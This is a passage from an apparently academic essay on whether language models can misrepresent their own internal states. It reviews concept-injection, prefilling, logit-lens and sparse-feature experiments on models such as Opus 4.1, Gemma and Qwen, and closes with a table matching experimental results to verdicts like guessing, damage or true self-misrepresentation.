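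All of this evidence comes from what models say. Lindsey counts an answer as introspection only if the model forms an internal representation of its own state before or while answering, and he acknowledges that he has not shown such a representation directly. So an experimenter who wanted to edit that representation would not know where to find it. Other researchers doubt that these answers depend on introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), for example, found that a linear probe on the model's input did as well as the model's answers in the tests it studied.

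### A word put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey changed what a model reported about the origin of its own words. Users can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called *prefilling*. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

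Next Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, so that it was present before the reply. Opus 4.1 then tended to accept "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of the two examples it gave the reason confidently, while in the other it started to give one but backed off because it seemed too strange.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept within a certain range of layers significantly reduced the rate at which Opus 4.1 disowned the word. He also injected an unrelated concept, to check that the effect did not come from interference in general. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on activations from before the word appeared, and not just on judging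 afterwards whether "bread" suited the sentence.

If the model's answer is about where the word came from, Lindsey induced a false claim about its origin. He wrote the word, and no injection can change that historical fact, so an injection can easily make the claim false. He planted misleading evidence that led the network to the false answer, rather than editing the answer directly, much as someone might slip a forged entry into a diary and later ask its owner what happened that day.

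But Lindsey asked whether the model *meant* to say "bread", which is a different question. If the injection would have led the model to say "bread" had he let it answer, then the edited network was, in a sense, about to say the word, and "I meant to say it" is partly true. The edit would have changed both the claim and what the claim is about, as raising the 12 to 24 does. This is a real possibility because Lindsey took the concept from states in which the model was about to talk about that word.

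A researcher could settle this by running the model with the injection but without the prefilled word, and seeing how often it said "bread". Lindsey did something similar in an experiment with a different purpose. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked it which word it was thinking about. Its answers matched the injected concept well above chance, and it could still copy out the sentence when asked. This worked best at the layer two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Injection at that layer did not make the model accept prefilled words, but injection slightly past the halfway point did. So there may be runs in which the model was disposed to say a word and still disowned it. In that case, whether it accepts a word doesn't depend only on whether it would have said it. However, the comparison doesn't show what the model would have said after injection at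 the layer that made it accept prefilled words.

The model answers the follow-up question after the word has appeared, and its answer is about that word and the processing before it. So even on the most favorable reading, the false claim is about an earlier state rather than the state that produces it. This is closer to Rosenthal's account, in which a separate thought is about an earlier state, than to Kriegel's, in which a single state represents itself.

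### Asking after the injection has gone

When an injection continues through the answer, the injected concept can affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by injecting a concept into the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The only remaining trace of the concept was in the model's *cache*, which stores some of its calculations for earlier parts of a conversation so that it need not repeat them.

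They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". With a plain question, the injection raised it from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, too small a change to notice by reading the answers. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states and a summary of Lindsey's results, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Norm-matched random noise had almost no effect, and the injection did not change the answers to factual questions with obvious answers. However, it shifted the probability of "yes" by as much as 25.8 percentage points on some misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

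In one version of the question, the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favor some concept, and asked whether it detected this. They had left the weights alone and injected the concept into the activations as before. With the same explanatory document, the model distinguished injection trials from controls with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent when the researchers described the procedure truthfully. But this accuracy score counts a "yes" as correct whenever there was an injection, even though each "yes" to the false version, read literally, was a mistake about how the concept had got there.

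This might be partial misrepresentation, since something had happened to the earlier activations and the model attributed it to the wrong cause. In Dretske's terms, the topic would be right and the comment wrong. But the researchers supplied the comment, and a model that said yes to any description of tampering would not have been claiming retraining in particular. A better test would ask the model to choose between the two descriptions.

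Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used a *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into words as though they came from the last layer. Under injection, "yes" began to emerge at about layer 48 of the model's 64. Its probability approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The same run can therefore contain a correct answer at layer 60 and a false one in the output, and a researcher who had not chosen a layer beforehand could report either. The case for treating layer 60 as the network's answer is also weaker than it looks, because the remaining layers process its activations before the network produces a word, and that word is often "no".

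Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe this only as evidence that the model can report an intervention and carries information about which concept was involved. When asked to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine, the model conveyed up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information. It almost always identified "programming", but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers accept that such results may show only that the injected pattern persisted, not that the model recognized it as something about its own state. Identification was best under a prompt with which the model detected injections no better than chance. They did not test whether the model could tell an injection from a change to the text. The effect of the prompt also varied between models, and the document that helped this one reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75 to 38 per cent.

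Removing the injection also changes what the answer is about. In Lindsey's main experiment, the state that produces the denial contains the injected concept. Here, the injection has ended by the time the model answers, so the answer describes an earlier state. Someone could define the state to include the whole cache, and the answer would then describe another part of the same state. But the whole state would represent itself only if Kriegel's disputed principle about indirect representation is true.

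### Networks that predict their own activations

Language models have to be asked about their states in words. A researcher can instead train a network to describe its activations in numbers, which makes the error easy to calculate. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this with networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Each network's output layer gave both its classification and a prediction of the activations in one or more of its earlier layers. During training, the network minimized

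> L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

Here L_c measures the classification error, a is the list of n actual activations, â is the predicted list, and w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. The squared term adds up the squared differences between the two lists.

This is close to the error condition, with â as the claimed value and a as the actual value. Training also gives the prediction the function of matching the activations. On Dretske's account of representation, that is a good reason to call a mismatch a mistake.

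Training can reduce the mismatch between an activation and its prediction by changing either or both. If an activation is 5 and the prediction is 3, training can raise the prediction, lower the activation or move both to 4. Premakumar and colleagues point out that the activations and the predictions both depend on the network's weights, and that nothing in the training procedure favors changing one over the other. Without the classification task, the network could succeed perfectly by setting every target activation to zero and always predicting zero, so its predictions would be correct but would never vary.

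The classification task prevented that outcome, but the networks did become simpler. Their final-layer weights were more tightly clustered, and a mathematical measure of their effective complexity fell. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the change to training favoring simple, regular activations, which are easier to predict. When self-prediction was weighted too heavily, the smallest digit classifiers failed to learn their main task. A low self-prediction error is poor evidence that a network has learned much about itself, because the network may have become simpler instead.

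The digit classifiers had an even easier route to accuracy. The output layer directly received the hidden activations it had to predict, so it could in principle just copy them. A perfect copy would be accurate because of how the network is wired, like the toy network whose fifth entry always equalled the count. A researcher could make the copy inaccurate by changing the copying weights. No later layer used the predictions, and the researchers removed those outputs before measuring complexity, so by the standard of use the predictions were claims only to the people who read them. They were also about an earlier layer, so counting them as self-representation again requires treating two parts of the network as one state.

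Later designs also have a target that changes during training, or they describe something else. In *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026), extra nodes learn to predict the network's activity, and training penalizes activity that differs from their predictions. According to the paper, the penalty should level off without disappearing, because learning the main task keeps changing the activity that the nodes predict.

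In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a system on the results of disabling or replacing its own components, then had it predict the effects of changes it had not tried. In a small artificial network with 24 components, increasing the number of trials on pairs of components from 4 to 56 reduced the system's average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate test, matching the changes with the wrong results during training raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the system's accuracy depended on real facts about the network. Its predictions can be false, and it was often wrong about how some components worked together. But the predictions are about what would happen if someone altered the network, which can be the same whatever state the network is in. Tomaszewski presents them as knowledge of the network's functional organization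 and says that they do not imply consciousness or introspection.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Language models sometimes make up facts about unfamiliar people, and researchers have traced some of these mistakes to activity that seems to indicate whether the model can recall the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into a few active features out of many possible ones. One feature was active almost exclusively for known items, and another almost exclusively for unknown ones.

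The researchers changed these features without changing the questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented a fact about him when the "known" feature was strengthened. These edits were large, around twice the size of the model's ordinary activations in those layers. For comparison, the researchers also applied random features at the same strength.

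If the features are claims about what the model can recall, strengthening "known" for Wilson Brown produces a false claim without changing what the model can recall, because the edit cannot give it facts it never learned. Strengthening "unknown" for a famous player is different. Ferrando and colleagues found that it reduced the attention that later parts of the network paid to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. As with the four-number list, changing the claim also changed the property it described. The model became less able to recall what it knew, so the claim "unknown" became at least partly true.

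The model made a related error without any editing. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. The two features shifted these answers in the expected directions, but only slightly.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and connected it to a mistake the model made without intervention. Activity that leads to a refusal is on by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

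In this experiment, an attempt to correct an error that arose during normal operation improved the output. But suppressing the same features can also make the model uncertain about things it knows, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. The improvement shows that later layers use the features, but it doesn't establish what the features represent.

The active features might concern the world, the network or the state. If they represented "this person is well known", they were accurate about Karpathy. If they represented "this network can name one of his papers", they were inaccurate about the network. The Anthropic researchers left open whether the mechanism reflects real awareness of the model's knowledge or a plausible guess from a familiar name. Someone could test this by training a model on many texts that mention an invented person without giving any facts, and on a few that give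 plenty of facts about another. A feature that tracked the number of mentions would represent familiarity, while one that tracked the facts would more likely represent the network's knowledge.

There is less reason to think that the features are about the state they belong to. Lindsey notes that the mechanism in Haiku seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts. In the smaller Gemma model, the features that best separate known from unknown items appear by about layer 9, while two of the components that retrieve facts are in layers 18 and 20. A feature at layer 9 can't reflect whether that retrieval has worked, because the retrieval hasn't happened yet. The feature can at most predict that the network will find an answer.

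## Telling a false self-description from other failures

When a language model denies an injection that is still running, its answer is false, but it may not be misrepresenting itself. It may be guessing, or its training may have taught it to deny having thoughts. It may have inferred its answer from the prompt, noticed only that something was odd, or described a different state from the one that produced the answer. These explanations predict different results, but researchers usually have to add a condition to the experiment to tell them apart.

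### Guesses and habits

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Lindsey's injection test on Google's Gemma3-27B. The base version, trained only to continue text, reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of control trials, which had no injection, and in about 40 per cent of trials with one. If half of all trials contain an injection, about 49 per cent of this model's "yes" answers are correct, which is no better than chance. Its false reports are guesses, so they do not misrepresent its state.

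*Post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed this. The post-trained Gemma reported about 39 per cent of the real injections and none in control trials, so every injection it reported was real. Its denials are less informative, because if half the trials contain an injection, 38 per cent of the trials that end in a denial also contain one.

Detection rates varied widely between concepts around that average. Gemma detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none. When "monuments" is injected, the model's denial is what it would have said without the injection. A researcher looking for errors should start with concepts like "trees", where a denial departs from the model's usually accurate reports.

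Macar and colleagues also tested versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved at successive stages of training. After the stage in which it learned to imitate good answers, the model still reported injections more often in control trials than in injected ones. It could tell the two apart only after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Preference pairs from any one subject area were enough to produce some of the effect, so the ability seems to be a side effect of training for something else. This makes it harder to use a network's training to determine what its "no" means.

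Post-training also makes the model more likely to deny having a thought. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes the model refuse requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In a separate test, they trained a single fixed vector and added it to the model's activations. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Many of the original denials therefore seem to come from a trained tendency to deny thoughts rather than a failure to register them.

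Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found signs of the same thing in two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They applied a logit lens to trials in which the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, before later layers reversed it. If a network's middle layers register the injection and only its output is wrong, the false answer is a failure to report the injection rather than a failure to detect it.

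The opposite habit is a general push towards "yes". To measure it, researchers compare *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities:

> Δ = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without

If Δ is just as large for questions unrelated to injection, the injection is only making the model more agreeable. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that this explained the whole increase in small open models, though they say larger models may differ.

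Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the real one. At many layers, an injection made Qwen report an injected thought in *another* model as often as in itself. At a layer where it did not, Qwen still reported feeling that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, Qwen answered "yes" more often to the question about its own state than to any of these others, so the push toward "yes" explains only part of the effect.

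A better remedy is to avoid yes-or-no questions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which. A push towards "yes" would not favor one word over another. They read the answer from the first word of output, so the model could not pick up clues from its own writing. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. But when the labels were digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of control trials, so its false alarms in that version look like guesses again.

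An injection can also simply damage the network. Lederman and Mahowald sensibly counted only coherent answers, but they kept some settings in which as few as 5 per cent of answers were coherent. A detection rate based on so small a share of answers may not be good evidence about the network. The usual control is to inject a random vector of the same size. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors left the models worse than chance at naming the word, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to produce correct answers.

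### Reading the prompt, or noticing that something is odd

A model can describe its state correctly without consulting it. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a language model's activations. The model then learned from labelled examples to predict a new sentence's group. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained simple classifiers on this task using only *embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words before a network processes them in context. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

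In another version, Singh and colleagues assigned the groups using a probe for whether a sentence described something unethical, but shuffled the ethical labels before training it. The groups still depended on the activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

The same weakness appeared in a test of how strongly a model holds on to a fact when the prompt contradicts it. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one measure of this for Llama-3-70B with 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 46 per cent when the model predicted its own. For Gemma-3-27B, the classifiers reached 57 per cent and the model 48 per cent.

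A wrong answer in such a test may be a bad inference from the input sentence, as when someone decides they must be tired because it is midnight. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the state while keeping the input the same. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection does this by design, but they object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone edited my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials.

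A third kind of trial therefore left the activations unedited and used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in everything it said. The table gives the percentage of answers that reported an injected thought when the only choices were an injection or nothing.

| Model | Normal trial | Concept injected | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
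| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when an obsessive prompt introduced the concept as when a researcher injected it. Part of the gap probably comes from a weak injection. Singh and colleagues injected at layer 8, while Macar and colleagues got a reporting rate of 39 per cent from the same model at layer 37. Even so, Gemma reported an injection that had not happened in response to nearly half of the obsessive prompts.

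Singh and colleagues also gave the models a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" in 40.2 per cent of injected trials and "prompt" in 37.6 per cent. They count this as a failure. But the model answered "injection" in only 17.3 per cent of trials with an obsessive prompt, so it may have been somewhat sensitive to the difference between an injection and a manipulated prompt. The results varied a lot between concepts.

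Whether a report on one of these trials is false depends on what it means.

| Trial | "Someone edited my activations" | "Something is unusual" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | False | False |
| Concept injected | True | True |
| Obsessive prompt | False | True |

Gemma's 48.5 per cent are false alarms on the first reading and correct reports on the second. A researcher can't tell from its answers which reading is right, because the two-choice question gave it no other way to report that something was odd. A missed injection is less ambiguous because the denial is false on both readings, provided the injection did make the state unusual. Misses are therefore better candidates for self-misrepresentation than false alarms, once the researcher has allowed for the habit of denial.

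A claim that something is unusual can still be about the state, as Zou and colleagues point out in defending anomaly detection as a form of introspection. But the target property then has to be how unusual the activations are compared with those in normal running. The researcher needs to measure this to get t(h), because the record of which trials had injections no longer gives it.

Singh and colleagues also warn that accurate reports may have simple causes. Suppose that injections make a state longer, in the sense of the length example, and that length directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The reports would then be accurate in most trials even if no part of the network represented an edit. Testing the model on unedited long states and on edited states of ordinary length would show whether the reports depend on length or on editing.

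The wording of a question can change what a "yes" means. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B a picture and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. With their standard prompt, the model reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials without one. With a paraphrase, and still no injection, it reported one for 93 per cent of pictures of objects and named associations such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. If the model took the paraphrased question to be about what the picture brought to mind, many of these answers were reasonable.

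Sometimes an edit to the state causes an error about the world rather than a false self-description. If the model says it sees a dog, for example, it is making a claim about the picture. On a blank gray picture, Gemma listed the injected concept as something it *saw* in 22.7 per cent of trials, and in 51 per cent when the injection was twice as strong. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts where the model processes the picture, it reported seeing them in nearly half of trials and almost never reported an injection.

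### A correct detection with the wrong name

Models often correctly report that a concept was injected but name the wrong one. This looks like partial misrepresentation. A false alarm, in which a model reports an injection that never happened, looks like empty misrepresentation. Both comparisons need care.

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen and collected 4,733 wrong names. Of these, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3 per cent. Other wrong names tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the researchers had injected. When prompted to name a word with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

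These names carry almost no information about the injection, so they fail the requirement that a claim vary with the property it describes. Suppose a witness to a burglary heard a window break but saw nobody, and would describe any burglar as a tall man. The witness is right that there was a burglar, but the description is filler, and "apple" seems to be filler too. If a model said "guitar" when it received "violin" and "lake" when it received "river", that would be much better evidence of partial misrepresentation, because the names would be wrong but still depend on the injections.

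Three further experiments suggest that detection and naming are separate processes. Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, where it was out of place. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4, and it caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Correct names also came later in the answer than the wrong guess "apple", which typically appeared about 12 words in. The right word took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The continuing injection seems to push the model towards the right word until the model says it.

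Lederman and Mahowald conclude that their models detect that something happened without detecting what. That may not hold for every model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared how often models named an injected concept when asked about injected thoughts and when asked only for the first word that came to mind. Under the same injections, Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept in 31.3 per cent of trials when asked about injected thoughts and in 3.3 per cent when asked for any word, so the injection alone does not explain how often it named the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B was more like Lederman and Mahowald's models. It reported 61 per cent of injections but named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, fewer than the 8.7 per cent when asked for any word.

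The base Gemma produced many false alarms, but they were guesses. Models that do track injections produce few. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 control trials with Qwen, although 30 trials can't rule out a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. The Gemma model from which Macar and colleagues had removed the refusal direction is a more promising case. If half the trials contained an injection, about nine in ten of its "yes" answers would be right, so each false alarm would be an exception to a normally reliable signal. A few could still be guesses, but a researcher could look inside the network on those trials to see whether the process that detects real injections had started without one.

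### Which state is the claim about?

Macar and colleagues traced much of that process in the post-trained Gemma. They used *transcoders*, trained approximations that break a layer's calculation into many features. The features that push the answer most strongly towards "no", called *gates*, are mainly in layers 45 to 61 and are most active when there is no injection. Other features, called *evidence carriers*, are mostly in the layers just after the injection at layer 37. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some respond to particular concepts. For example, a carrier for geological terms responds to "granite". There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them is essential. If their combined effect suppresses the gates enough, the model stops defaulting to "no" and can report the injection.

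Editing these features changed the answers. Resetting the top gates to their uninjected values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Giving an uninjected run the gate values from an injected run made the model report an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it.

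Resetting the gates is a good way to induce a false claim, because it moves the answer towards "no" while the injection remains. The reverse edit is less suitable because, although the researchers injected no concept, they did change the gates, so a report that someone had edited the activations would be true.

The claim and its target may belong to the same state here. In a model like Gemma, each layer adds its results to a running total for each word and passes that total on. If the injection covers the place where the model answers, as in Lindsey's design, the total at layer 45 can contain both the injected vector and the "no" that the gates have added. If we define h as this total, it is a single list of numbers that includes a claim about itself, like the toy list whose fifth entry counts the non-zero entries. Adding the "no" doesn't change whether someone injected a vector, so the claim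 isn't circular in the way a claim about length is.

This interpretation has two weaknesses. First, the carriers respond to the total as it was several layers earlier, before the gates added anything, so the "no" may be about that earlier state. Second, a gate's activity may not be a claim at all, just as a smoke alarm's silence isn't a claim that there is no fire. The gates are a little more like a claim than the silent alarm is, because they are most active when nothing has happened. But Macar and colleagues haven't shown that the network uses the gates for anything besides answering such questions.

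In Zou and colleagues' task, the claim and the target are in different states, because the model answers at the end of the prompt and the injection is at one of ten earlier words. *Attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring information from one word to another, connect the two. Zou and colleagues found a set of 32 heads, which they call gate heads, that influence whether the model reports any position. They also found one or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, that help select which position.

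When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different word, the model often named that word even though the injection had not moved. They then took a run with no injection and gave it gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one word and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent, although neither word had an injection in that run. The researchers could in effect choose what the model falsely claimed, which is good evidence that the claim can differ from the facts. But here one state represents another, as in Rosenthal's theory, and this would count as self-misrepresentation only under Kriegel's disputed principle about indirect representation.

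A report can also fail because the state it seems to describe didn't cause it. In *causal bypassing*, an intervention affects the state and the report by separate routes, so the two agree without one depending on the other. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in models trained to report simple signals in their activations. A researcher can test for it by restoring the state to its original value while leaving the intervention's other effects in place. If the report doesn't change, it was not about that state in any useful sense.

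Measuring a state at the wrong time can also make a self-description look false. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares language models' numerical ratings of their own states with probes for emotional directions in their activations. Asking for the rating changes the activations, and the rating mostly matches the activations after the question. A researcher who measured only before the question would find a mismatch and might call the rating wrong, even though it was roughly right about the later state. Measuring both before and after the question would avoid this mistake.

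### Acting on the claim, and repairing it

If a researcher rules out these explanations, the state may be misrepresenting itself. The researcher can also look for positive evidence. If the state does misrepresent itself, the rest of the network should use the claimed value instead of the actual one, and correcting the claim should improve the network's performance.

Studies of *abstention*, a model's declining to answer a question, provide evidence of the first sign. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering a model's internal confidence changes how often it abstains, and the change in confidence accounts for 67 per cent of the effect. Another 26 per cent comes from a change in policy, such as how much confidence the model needs before it answers. In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even though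 it predicted whether the answer was correct less well than confidence calculated from output probabilities.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the two values further. In Google's Gemma 4, one direction in the activations predicts whether the model will commit to an answer, and it is nearly orthogonal to the direction that predicts whether the answer is correct. Steering towards low reported confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. So the model's behavior can follow its reported reliability separately from its correctness. As with the population code, though, confidence in an answer may still be a claim about the world.

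Repair is the more demanding sign. Suppose that later layers have to scale the list (3, 4, 0, 6) from the length example to a length of 1. If they do so by dividing it by its claimed length, then

> length after division = t(h) / c(h)

which is 7.81/6.5, or 1.20. The researcher can predict this figure from the two values before running the later layers. If the later layers measured the length for themselves, the result would be 1 despite the false claim, and if the edit had merely damaged the network, there would be no reason to expect 1.20 in particular.

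Three edits test the prediction.

| Edit | Size of edit | Claimed length | Actual length | Length after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: (3, 4, 0, 6) | 0 | 6.5 | 7.81 | 1.20 |
| Correct the claim: (3, 4, 0, 12) | 6 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Leave the error alone: (1, 1, 4.8, 6) | 6 | 6.5 | 7.81 | 1.20 |
| Raise the claim too far: (3, 4, 0, 24) | 18 | 26 | 24.5 | 0.94 |

The second edit is a control for the first. It moves the state just as far but changes neither the claimed length nor the actual length, so it should not help. The third checks that a larger edit in the helpful direction isn't always better. If the network's output kept improving as the claim rose past the truth, the researcher would have found a way to improve the output, but not an error about length.

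A comparable edit to a language model worked under one prompt and failed under others. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma about injected thoughts before asking about the picture, it denied every injection. They used responses to half of the concepts under their standard prompt to calculate a vector pointing from states that led to "no" towards states that led to "yes". They added this vector at layer 45 in trials with the other half. Gemma then reported 80 per cent of injections, and in 38.7 per cent of trials it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. The vector contained nothing specific to those concepts, so the names must have come from information already in the network.

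With the standard prompt, however, the same vector at the same strength produced false alarms in 83 per cent of control trials, in which Gemma reported thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". The vector pushed the model towards "yes" whether or not a concept had been injected. With a third prompt, adapted from Lindsey's, the vector made Gemma answer "yes" more often, but Gemma named the concept correctly in only 2.7 per cent of trials. In about half of the trials, it still listed the injected concept as something it saw.

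A repair has to leave true claims unchanged, because any push towards "yes" will correct a false "no" but also make a true "no" false. With the prompt where the repair seemed to work, there was one false alarm in 12 control trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 38 per cent. The vector also corrected only the answer, and nothing else the model did depended on that answer. A stronger test would use a task in which the model had to discount injected concepts when it described a picture. If the vector stopped the model from describing objects that weren't there, and a different vector of the same size didn't, the false "no" would have been affecting the model's other behaviour.

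The table below matches patterns of results to verdicts. Each verdict assumes that the researcher fixed the reading of the claim in advance.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model reports injections as often without one as with one | Guessing |
| Injection also produces "yes" to absurd questions, at the same rate | A general push towards "yes" |
| Random vectors of the same size have the same effect | Damage, or a response to any disturbance |
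| A classifier that sees only the input does as well as the model | Probably an inference from the input |
| The model also reports an injection when only the prompt is odd | False if the claim is about editing, true if it is about something unusual |
| The injected concept turns up as an object in the picture | An error about the world |
| Middle layers favor "yes" and the output is "no" | Probably a failure of reporting |
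| The model detects the injection, but its wrong names don't depend on the concept | A correct detection with a guess attached |
| Its wrong names vary with the concept | Partial misrepresentation of the state that the name describes |
| A normally reliable detection process starts without an injection | Empty misrepresentation, if the claim is about injection |
| The claim is false, but its target is at another word or an earlier moment | One state misrepresenting another |
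| The claim and its target are in one state, later layers act on the false value, and correcting it repairs the output when an equal-sized control edit does not | Self-misrepresentation |
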